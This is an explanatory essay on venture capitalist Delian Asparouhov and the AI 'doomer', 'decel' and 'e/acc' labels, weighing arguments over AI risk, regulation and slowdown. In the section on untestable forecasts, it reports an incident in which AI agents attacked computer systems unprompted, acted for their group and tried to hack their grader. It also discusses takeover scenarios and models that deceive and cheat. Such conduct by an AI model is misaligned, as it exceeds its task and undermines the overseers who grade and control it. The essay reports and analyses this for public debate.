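# Delian Asparouhov and the argument over AI "doomers" and "decels"

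## Who Delian Asparouhov is, and what "doomer", "decel" and "e/acc" mean

Delian Asparouhov is a Bulgarian venture capitalist who works in the United States. He is a partner at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and the president and co-founder of Varda Space Industries, which is trying to manufacture medicines in orbit. He also co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, an annual meeting of technology executives and Washington officials. His work puts him close to an argument about how fast artificial intelligence should advance. People who want it to advance faster call their opponents "doomers" and "decels".

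"Doomer" and "decel" are mostly insults. Together they cover opinions about extinction, the pace of research and law, and a person can hold some of these opinions and reject the rest.

### Asparouhov's work

While an undergraduate at MIT, Asparouhov won a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who leave university to build something, and moved to Silicon Valley, according to The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast's *Episode 12 with Delian Asparouhov*. His speaker biography for the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, lists his past roles as founder of the healthcare company Nightingale, head of growth at the online retailer Teespring, and principal at Khosla Ventures. He joined Founders Fund as a principal in 2019 and became a partner in 2023, according to the investor directory of the venture firm NFX.

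Asparouhov started Varda in late 2020 and wanted one of its small drug factories in space within two and a half years. MacColl wrote in The Information's profile *The Overlapping Galaxies of Delian Asparouhov* that five to ten years would have been a more reasonable forecast, but the first capsule was ready to fly in 2023. The company's idea is that the ingredients of a medicine crystallize differently without gravity's pull, so a capsule in orbit can produce forms that no factory on Earth can. The capsule returns to Earth at hypersonic speeds, which also makes it useful to the US military for testing equipment. *Varda Raises $251M Series D* (Feldscher, 2026) put the company's value at $1.6 billion in September 2026 and named Founders Fund among the investors in the round.

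Gorman (2026) reported in *Varda's Prescription for Growth, From CEO Will Bruey* that Varda's fifth re-entry of 2026 was due to land in South Australia on December 4. The capsule carried an experiment on PROTACs, large molecules that can treat some cancers but are hard to make into a pill. Bruey, who runs the company day to day, expects to be ready for animal studies in 2028 or 2029, so patients are years away from taking anything Varda makes. None of this is AI work, and it doesn't commit Asparouhov to an opinion about AI.

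The Hill & Valley Forum is more closely related to the AI argument. Asparouhov co-founded it with Christian Garrett, a partner at the investment firm 137 Ventures, and Jacob Helberg, who has since become an under secretary of state. It grew out of a plan for a 40-person get-together, according to Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025). In July 2025 the forum co-hosted a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race", headlined by President Trump. Axios' *OpenAI and Palantir execs to headline Hill & Valley Forum* (2026) lists executives from OpenAI and from the defense software company Palantir among the speakers for the forum's own 2026 meeting.

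In a press release that March, the Hill & Valley Forum (2026) called itself a "bipartisan, bicoastal alliance of technology accelerationists". The phrase is the organization's, not Asparouhov's, and it doesn't necessarily imply a view on whether AI might kill everyone. An organization can want America to build faster than its rivals without taking a position on that risk. The same release announced sessions on critical minerals, European industry and biotech supply chains alongside the one on AI, and the mission statement on the Forum's page *Why We're Here* is about geopolitical competition.

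Founders Fund, though, has invested heavily in AI. It spent a $4.6 billion fund on seven startups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI coding company Cognition, at an average of $600 million each, and asked its investors for more within two years, as Hornstein reported in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI Stoke Brisk Pace of VC Fundraising*. Anthropic (2026) named the firm as a co-leader of its $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The firm has also invested in Crusoe, which builds data centers, and General Matter, a nuclear fuel startup, as Kruppa reported in The Information's *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI*.

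So Asparouhov is a partner in a firm, Founders Fund, that gains if AI companies grow. That is relevant to his remarks on AI, though a financial interest is not evidence of what a person believes. Nor does this interest clearly favor one side of the argument. Two of the firm's biggest AI investments are in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and on a loose use of the word, both executives would count as doomers.

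Asparouhov also posts on X as @zebulgar, according to The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast. Readers can't infer from his jobs what he has said about AI's critics there and elsewhere.

### What the labels mean

An *AI doomer* is someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill humanity or permanently disempower it. The name is mostly mocking, though some people have adopted it for themselves. Doomers fear an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. People who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and people who put it at nine in ten are both likely to be called doomers, although they might disagree about nearly everything that should be done in response.

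*Decel*, short for "decelerationist", is a mocking name for someone who wants AI development slowed or more tightly regulated. Using one word for both positions causes confusion.

*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It has been a major source of funding and staff for AI safety work, so people who dislike that work often treat "EA" as another word for "doomer". But many effective altruists work on malaria or factory farming instead, and many people who worry about AI have never been involved in the movement.

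*Effective accelerationism* (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is an online movement that began in 2022. Its supporters believe technology, especially AI, should advance as fast as possible. The name is a play on effective altruism. Supporters did a lot to popularize "doomer" and "decel" as insults, but many people who use the words have no attachment to e/acc.

### Three claims that the labels run together

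Behind the insults are three different claims:

1. AI poses an existential risk.
2. AI development should slow down.
3. The state should regulate AI.

The first claim is a prediction and the other two are recommendations. Getting from the first to the second requires the premise that going slower would make the outcome safer, which it might not if it handed the lead to somebody more reckless. Getting to the third requires the premise that governments can write rules that work and will enforce them. People who accept all these premises hold all three claims, and the labels fit them best. But each premise is open to dispute, so a person can hold any one of the claims alone.

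A doomer may want neither a slowdown in AI research nor new laws. The 2023 statement on existential risk called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority, but it did not mention the pace of research or legislation. An engineer could sign it in good faith while believing that powerful AI could kill everyone, that somebody will build it regardless, that the best hope is for careful people to build it first, and that legislators understand the technology too poorly to help.

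People can want AI development to slow down without fearing extinction. In *Tech Right*, a November 2026 episode of their podcast, Hughes and Eisikovits traced public resistance to AI to worries about lost jobs, decaying institutions and monopoly. An illustrator might share those worries and want AI companies to slow down, but find talk of killer machines silly and distrust the government enough to rely on boycotts and union contracts instead. That illustrator would be a decel but not a doomer.

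The same podcast episode describes a real position that supports regulation alone. This "technoprogressive" position holds that public institutions, labor protections and social welfare should guide the development of technology. Its case for the state to steer AI doesn't depend on a risk of extinction, and steering AI need not mean slowing it down. For example, a rule about who shares in the profits, or who pays when a system does harm, need not delay the next model.

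Some critics fall outside this scheme. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, dismissed talk of imminent superintelligence as "typical Silicon Valley speculative hype". She complained that the public debate treats AI as the most transformative technology of all time, something people "can only adapt" to. Accelerationists and doomers both tend to believe that. Someone who thinks AI is overrated therefore disagrees with both camps, but still gets called a decel if they call for slower development.

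Three yes-or-no claims can be combined in eight ways, which is too many for two nicknames to distinguish. Readers can therefore learn very little about someone's opinions from a joke about "doomers". The person who made it may think that extinction is a fantasy, that the danger is real but a pause would make it worse, or only that people who keep talking about it are tiresome.

### How e/acc began

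The rest of the story is history, from 2022 and 2023, but the vocabulary comes out of it.

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes the reception as mixed. Several users asked, with some swearing, what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism, an older idea that was fashionable around 2017, was now "just a buzzword".

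Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave a fuller account that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a set of bullet points they described as quickly put together. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to take in and use up more of that energy, a process called dissipative adaptation. They present life as a product of this process and extend the idea to civilizations. Smarter civilizations are better at finding and using energy, so on this account the universe is biased towards them. Effective accelerationism, they write in a passage quoted in the essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, means following this "will of the universe" and hurrying towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity", where technology and markets have driven growth as far as it can go.

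The last step is the weak one. Even if the physics is right and matter does tend towards greater intelligence, it does not follow that anyone ought to help it along, just as iron's tendency to rust does not give anyone a duty to help it rust. The argument also does not guarantee that the greater and smarter civilizations will have humans in them. Jezos and bayeslord saw this and were not much troubled. They wrote that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" would be counter-productive.

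On this point, e/acc and the doomers are fairly close. Both can picture a future in which machines have taken over from people, and much of their disagreement is about whether that would be bad. This does not mean the founders of e/acc care only about growth. They argued that "zombie" intelligences were not a worry because evolution would work against them. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, an otherwise critical commentary, concluded from such passages that it was simply false to accuse Jezos of not caring about consciousness.

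The e/acc movement also had a simpler message, that technology is good and its critics are holding it back. Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably did not do so because of the thermodynamics. The investor Joe Lonsdale described the movement as a "cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements". Its view about money also set it directly against effective altruism. In a post that Mother Jones quoted, the Beff Jezos account called giving to charity a waste, on the grounds that a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a company does, and told people to invest in startups instead.

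E/acc called itself leaderless, but its best-known voice was an account named Beff Jezos. In late 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon was behind the account. It had about 67,000 followers by then, according to Studio Dirt. Verdon is a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, Fortune (2023) reported.

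By then the much more famous Marc Andreessen had taken up the same themes. He co-created the early web browser Mosaic and co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in dozens of AI companies. His June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, left out the physics, and readers didn't need to know who Beff Jezos was to follow it. Andreessen argued that AI would improve almost everything people care about, that the fear of it was a moral panic, and that some of those calling for rules stood to profit from them. This last charge is one of *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

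Andreessen made the connection explicit in October 2023 in a second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed the Beff Jezos and bayeslord accounts among its "patron saints". Three years later, Hughes and Eisikovits put the manifesto at the top of the show notes for their episode on the "Tech Right". They recorded the episode after US elections that they considered a major setback for that faction.

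## What Asparouhov is on record as saying about AI and its critics

Asparouhov talks about AI in public mainly as an investor, discussing which companies will make money from it and whether Americans should fund Chinese ones. There is no traceable post in which he mocks doomers, decels or effective altruists, or comments on the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, AI safety bills or calls for a slowdown. There is also no traceable reply to him from a safety advocate.

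This doesn't show that he never wrote such a post. Search engines index X incompletely, users delete posts, and a remark in someone else's thread is easy to miss.

### What he posts and talks about

In June 2026 the news site Digg published a profile of Asparouhov's account based on 200 recent posts. Digg sorted the posts into seven topics, such as investments, space and defense. AI risk was not one of them, so it probably wasn't among his main subjects at the time.

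The profile can't establish much more than that. The seven shares add up to about 100%, which might mean that every post fitted one of the topics, or that Digg left out the minor topics and rescaled the rest. If Digg rounded each share to the nearest whole percent, the seven could be wrong by up to 3.5 points in total, which is seven posts out of 200. Digg might also have counted a post about a defense startup as defense even if it included a joke about decels. Posts from 2026 also don't show what he wrote in 2023, the year of Altman's dismissal and Andreessen's manifesto.

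The closest that any of Asparouhov's traceable interviews comes to the doomers' vocabulary is a host's pun on "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. A host of the daily technology talk show TBPN (2025) asked him in May of that year, "instead of p doom, what's your p dome?", referring to the Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States. Asparouhov answered seriously and at length about the cost of shooting down missiles from orbit, and AI did not come up.

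TBPN Digest, a site that summarizes the show, lists 20 interviews with Asparouhov between February 2025 and March 2026. Three of the headlines mention AI, in connection with health insurance paperwork, profit margins and Trump's executive orders. The others are mostly about spacecraft, defense budgets and venture capital. None of the headlines is about AI risk, though they leave out most of what was said in the interviews.

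Even a genuine jibe at doomers would be hard to interpret, because Asparouhov is divisive on purpose. In July 2024 he told the venture capital podcast 20VC that a polarizing public persona loses him some founders and wins him others, according to a summary of the episode, *Twitter's Most Controversial VC Delian Asparouhov* (2024). He also said that Brian Singerman, a colleague at Founders Fund, had taken him aside about six times in five years over his tweets. His one self-correction was to attack ideas and not people. If he posts partly to show founders what sort of investor he is, a joke about decels would be better evidence of whom he wants to do business with than of how likely he thinks extinction is.

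### AI as a business

In the same interview, Asparouhov argued that AI is bad news for people who invest in software. Software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription, appealed to investors because supplying one more customer costs almost nothing. But AI makes the product cheap to copy. In his example, two Stanford students could reproduce a company's software for plumbers in a weekend, and returns would fall towards zero.

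He thought brand and distribution might survive this. He compared ServiceTitan, which sells software to tradespeople, to the luxury group LVMH rather than to Tesla. He expected the best returns of the next decade to come from businesses that need a lot of equipment and hard science, in fields like aerospace, defense, biotech and materials.

This conclusion was convenient for Asparouhov, who had specialized in aerospace since 2017 and co-founded Varda. It also assumes that AI will be very good at programming. People who fear powerful AI tend to expect that too, so a doomer could accept every step of the argument.

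A year later, in August 2025, he shared figures from a group chat about spending on AI that he believed to be roughly accurate, according to TBPN Digest's *Delian Asparouhov on AI gross margins, private credit replacing IPOs* (2025). In that account, a user pays $1 to the maker of an AI app, who pays $5 to the company that built the underlying model. That company pays $7 to a cloud provider, which pays $13 to a chipmaker.

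On those numbers, the app maker is $4 short, the model company $2 and the cloud provider $6. Together, these shortfalls account for $12 of the chipmaker's $13, which has to come from investors or other lines of business. The $6 figure probably overstates the problem, because a cloud provider keeps renting out its chips for years after buying them.

Asparouhov thought the one credible way out was for models to become much cheaper to run. The Chinese company DeepSeek had quickly cut the running cost of reasoning models about twentyfold, and he was cautiously optimistic that more savings would follow. He also thought the boom could last. AI investment had reached about 1.3% of GDP, slightly more than the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s and far less than the railroad boom a century earlier, which came close to 9%. Meta and Microsoft can pay for data centers with profits from advertising and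 business software, whereas fiber and railroad companies needed income from their networks to keep building.

The same TBPN Digest summary mentions a "fast-takeoff crowd", for which Asparouhov cited the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who think AI investment could reach 50% of GDP if scaling keeps working. The phrase may be the site's own. A "fast takeoff" is a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, and many doomers fear one. Here, though, the phrase refers to a forecast about spending, and the summary contains no ridicule.

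In Asparouhov's July 2025 interview, one of the hosts raised the point that a country gains little from training its own AI model if its citizens use ChatGPT anyway. TBPN Digest's summary credits Asparouhov with the point, so summaries like this one need some caution.

The day after the interview about margins, Asparouhov debated Everett Randle of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins on TBPN about whether high-margin software or capital-intensive hardware makes the better investment. The debate's title, "Slop vs. Steel", might lead a reader to expect an argument about AI, because "slop" is a common insult for bad AI output.

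### The quarrel with Benchmark over Manus

Asparouhov's harshest traceable remarks about AI were about China and were aimed at other investors. In late April 2025, Bloomberg News reported that Benchmark, an early investor in eBay, Twitter and Uber, was investing in the startup behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out complex tasks on its own. The startup was founded in China. Benchmark led the $75 million investment.

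Asparouhov wrote on X that he was not calling Benchmark's partners Chinese assets, "But they are def assets to China". Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) quoted the post on May 9. The post is a pun on "asset", which can mean a spy, and on its own it might be an accusation or just a joke.

In July he made the point without the pun. "You're just investing into your enemy," he said in Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). He compared the investment to paying for the Russian space program in 1972 and asked, "Why would we be funding the Chinese AI race in 2025?" These plain statements show that the joke expressed a position. A joke about decels would need similar support before anyone could treat it as his considered view.

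Benchmark declined to comment when Semafor asked about the deal. The Treasury Department had asked whether the investment fell under new restrictions on funding Chinese AI, and Benchmark's lawyers answered that Manus trained no models of its own and ran on models from other companies, including Anthropic. They added that the startup wasn't technically Chinese, since its parent was a Cayman Islands company. Manus had staff in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China, and kept its data on servers outside China.

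That answers the legal question fairly well, but it is less convincing as a reply to Asparouhov, who was complaining about helping a rival rather than breaking the rules. A company can advance AI without training a model, because some recent progress has come from better ways of running existing ones. Manus's chief scientist had written that its agent showed "emergent capabilities".

A stronger objection to Asparouhov's position is that cutting China off might backfire. Bill Gurley, a general partner at Benchmark, had argued in April that restricting sales of Nvidia's chips would speed up Chinese AI innovation. His post was about chips and was not a reply to Asparouhov, but a similar argument could apply to investment. If Chinese startups can find investors elsewhere, an American refusal to fund them may do them little harm and reduce the United States' influence over them.

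Later events gave both sides some evidence. The startup moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta said it was buying it for more than $2 billion, according to Hornstein in *The Asterisk on Benchmark’s Manus Exit*. The sale would have put a company founded in Beijing into American hands, which fits poorly with the claim that backing it was an investment in the enemy. But in April 2026 Chinese regulators said they were blocking the sale and would force the companies to undo it. In *Manus-Meta breakup could spell trouble for AI startups* (2026), Semafor interpreted the decision as aimed at future startups that might leave China the same way. Beijing evidently thought it still had a claim on the company after the move, which supports Asparouhov's view that this was a Chinese asset.

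A June 2025 headline on TBPN Digest credits him with another complaint about Benchmark, that it pushed out the founder of the chat platform Discord because of frustrations over Discord's path to a stock market listing. Founders Fund competes with Benchmark for deals, and on 20VC Asparouhov had defended his firm's near-absolute commitment to never removing founders. Both complaints also suited his firm, though that doesn't make either of them insincere.

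### How close he is to e/acc

Someone might count as a supporter of e/acc by calling themselves one, asserting its claims, or associating with people who do. Asparouhov clearly meets only the last and weakest of these tests.

Asparouhov does not call himself e/acc in any traceable statement. The nearest label is "technology accelerationists", which is the Hill & Valley Forum's phrase, not his own.

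Asparouhov has said things that supporters of e/acc would probably like. In July 2025 he praised an Eastern European company that expected to turn a construction site into an office in three and a half weeks, with crews working around the clock and almost no regulatory friction, according to TBPN Digest. He contrasted it with a French robotics business that had to close because it could not afford the legally required severance pay for layoffs. Plenty of businesspeople with no interest in e/acc would make the same complaints about permits and labor law.

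Asparouhov predicted on 20VC that humanity will split into several species within 100 to 200 years, through embryo selection, gene editing and the pressures of living away from Earth. This recalls the lack of attachment to "the human form" in e/acc's founding notes. But he was forecasting biological change and did not state a role for AI, and predicting a change is different from urging everyone to speed it up.

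His position on Manus fits badly with e/acc's main claim. If AI should advance as fast as possible, a capable new agent and the investment in it are welcome wherever its makers come from. Asparouhov wanted American investors to keep their money out of Chinese AI, presumably to slow it down. In the literal sense of the word, that is a decel position, though only toward China. A supporter of e/acc could reply that AI will advance fastest in the long run if America stays ahead. That might be true, but it's a claim about geopolitics, and the movement's argument from physics is no reason to prefer American AI to Chinese AI.

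Asparouhov co-hosted the July 2025 summit at which Trump was due to sign executive orders on AI. He worked on it with the team behind the *All-In* podcast, and the main policy architects were David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, and Michael Kratsios, its head of science and technology. But according to TBPN Digest, he described support for AI as bipartisan, and two Democratic members of Congress, Ted Lieu and George Whitesides, were due to appear. The program focused on data centers, energy and industrial robots. His remarks about Benchmark suggest that concern about China could explain why he took part.

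## The arguments behind the labels, and the replies to them

There are at least four arguments behind the mockery of doomers: nobody can test a forecast of doom, the warnings serve the people who give them, effective altruists have shown they can't govern AI, and slowing down would cost lives and help China. Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and others have made these arguments, but Asparouhov isn't on record as using any of them against AI's critics.

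### Forecasts that nobody can test

In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that current training methods would give a very powerful AI preferences alien to ours, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In a hostile reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants AI to automate work, called the book's method closer to theology than to science (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

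Their argument has two premises. The first is that a theory about how training shapes AI is worth believing only if today's AI could prove it wrong. The second is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory either makes no predictions that can be tested on today's AI or makes ones that fail. Millions of people use chatbots every day, often in situations that the training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

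Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly behavior is weak evidence that it is friendly when a company has trained it to seem that way. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They also argue that the book's real-world examples, such as an AI that cheated on coding tasks and one that called itself "MechaHitler", show human vices rather than alien ones.

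Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a user reposted the essay, thought the word "alien" was a distraction. One pointed out that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. Another argued that some dangers can't show up early. A weak model can't carry out a long deception, so its failure to do so is little evidence of what a stronger one would do.

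The point about weak models is the better reply because it identifies what the two sides disagree about. Both expect weak AI to be harmless most of the time, so years of harmless chatbots can't show which side is right. They disagree about the period when AI can sometimes resist control but can't yet take over. Barnett and colleagues expect this period to give engineers time to find and fix failures, as they did with cars and planes. They compare AI at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which can't conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares think that fixes found then would still have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to take over, and that nobody can test this beforehand.

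Some evidence about the middle period has since appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The agents went far beyond their task, as doomers had feared, but people noticed and nobody was hurt, as Barnett and colleagues would have hoped. Barnett and colleagues could add that fanatical loyalty to a group is a very human failing, but the resemblance wouldn't make a stronger swarm any safer.

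The complaint about testing is strongest against claims of near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, and a claim that strong needs more support than parables. The complaint is much weaker against someone who puts the risk at one in ten, because that estimate already reflects the uncertainty people should have if nobody can run the decisive test yet.

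### Warnings that serve the people who give them

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed an idea from the history of Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers stood to profit from the ban. He argued that the fear of AI has its bootleggers too, executives who would gain if new rules kept smaller competitors out. Critics on the left have a different version. The technology writer Paris Marx called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI products and draws attention away from more ordinary harms, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

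Both versions assume that AI companies profit from the warnings, and that this is why people give them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) disputed the second assumption by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company ties and nothing to sell. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

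Most of the researchers surveyed had nothing to market, so their answers make it hard to believe that the fear is a marketing campaign. The survey doesn't show that the risk is 10%, though, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

Alexander also listed people whose warnings cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize it. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 over what he called "gambling with our lives". Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in technology.

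This is good evidence that the people warning about AI are sincere. It is weaker evidence against regulatory capture, because a sincere person can still propose rules that suit their company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made this objection to Amodei's call for a slowdown. He accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf still thought an unregulated race was likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that somebody other than the AI companies should set its pace.

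Proving that AI executives have a motive to warn of extinction wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous. If they would give the same warnings whether or not there was any danger, the warnings are not evidence either way, and hearing them shouldn't change a listener's estimate of the risk. Someone who already put the risk at 5% should leave it at 5%, not cut it to zero.

People who aren't worried about AI can also have financial motives. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, dismisses the danger that the other two warn about, and he runs a $3 billion AI company. If readers dismissed the views of everyone with a financial interest in AI, they would have to dismiss LeCun and Andreessen along with Amodei and Altman. That would leave mostly academics, and the survey suggests many of them are worried.

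### Effective altruism and the OpenAI board

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman and rehired him within a week, after nearly all of the company's staff had threatened to leave. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) calls the episode "The Blip". Two of the four directors who dismissed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Khosla, whose venture firm was an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the board's "religion" of effective altruism, misapplied, could have set back the world's progress toward the benefits of AI.

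His argument depends on effective altruism having caused the dismissal, which is doubtful. The other two directors who voted for it were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI found that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of worries about safety or the pace of development. A board without effective altruists might also have dismissed him and handled it just as badly.

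Even Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to nonprofits linked to effective altruism, conceded part of the point. He said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world shouldn't rely on them. But his concession doesn't help people who want AI left alone. If a company's board can't restrain it because staff and investors can reverse the board's decision in days, anyone who thinks AI needs restraining has a stronger reason to want laws.

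In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its board, which suggests that it doesn't think fear of AI makes someone unfit to govern the company. Christiano had worked on safety at OpenAI and left in 2021 to found a research nonprofit. Alexander recounts that Christiano has put the chance of doom at "50/50" shortly after AI reaches human level, which makes him a doomer on almost any definition. The directors of 2023 lost their fight with the chief executive, and Christiano's appointment doesn't show that he would win one.

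### The cost of slowing down

Andreessen argues in his manifesto that slowing AI will cost lives, and that allowing deaths that an AI would have prevented, had someone not blocked it, is "a form of murder". In an earlier essay, he argued that China wants AI for authoritarian control and that the United States must not let China win. He assumes that AI will bring enormous benefits, that a delay would postpone them, and that China won't wait.

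Amodei accepts most of this. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first.

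Amodei disagrees with Andreessen about the value of extra time. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. It would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study how that happens and how to prevent it. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

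His November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. A company that developed a much more capable model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait.

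The waiting period would probably delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly reported that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates come from models built by Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project.

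A short delay also does less harm, and that harm can be roughly weighed against the reduction in risk. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A delay of 126 days would then lead to about 21 million deaths. Since about 8 billion people are alive, cutting the risk of extinction by roughly a quarter of a percentage point would save as many lives on average. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a thousand should therefore refuse the delay, while someone who puts it at one in ten should accept it if four months of work would remove a fortieth of the danger. The calculation leaves out future generations and every benefit of AI besides longer life, but it suggests that the disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk and how much the time would help.

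China is the harder problem. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's answer, which is that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as ending sales of powerful chips to it. If export controls slow China while safety rules slow the United States, the gap between them need not close.

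But the controls also make it harder to get China to agree to anything. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Lifland thinks an agreement is probably necessary, because making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He wants to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

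Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on December 7 that Amodei has since said he would support a pause if it were global, it included China and others could verify it. Such a pause would address the fear of losing a race, but not Andreessen's complaint about delayed cures.

### Two people who don't fit the labels

Amodei believes AI could be catastrophic and wants to slow it down and have the state regulate it. By the usual definitions, that makes him a doomer and a decel. He also runs a leading AI company and hopes AI will cure most diseases within a decade, which is close to what accelerationists want.

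Amodei has critics on both sides of the argument. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) calls him an effective altruist and says he must be "the most annoying CEO in the country". Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about AI than the newspaper's editors are, complains that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and drawing its rivals along. Amodei argues that his company spreads good safety practices by competing, since rivals copy whatever attracts the best recruits, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Whether Anthropic makes the world safer depends on which effect is larger.

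Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to get AI to act as people intend. According to Wennerberg, he wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger is a doomer in the plain sense of the word. But the insult suggests an outsider who wants the industry to fail, and he works for one of its leading companies. His estimate alone doesn't show whether he is a decel.

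Wennerberg finds people like Hubinger hard to believe for a different reason. He argues that most people who saw a serious chance of extinction would be frantic, whereas safety researchers discuss it calmly and make charts. He accepts that they mean what they say, but his reaction helps explain why others doubt their sincerity. Calm is poor evidence of insincerity, though, since surgeons discuss the chance that a patient will die in much the same tone.

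### What ridicule does to an argument

PLZDONTKILLUS, a residency for people who make videos about AI risk, drew some of the sharpest traceable ridicule of doomers. Its fellows lived rent-free throughout July at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, and had to post a short video every day or leave, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. MIRI paid for part of the residency.

Andreessen responded that the "inner party" of AI doomerism was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", and that its "outer party" was young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, said doomers were creating "psyop factories" and would cause mass anxiety "more dangerous than the AI products themselves". *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, an essay that quotes both posts, sides with the accelerationists but warns that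 their cavalier enthusiasm strikes people as unhinged.

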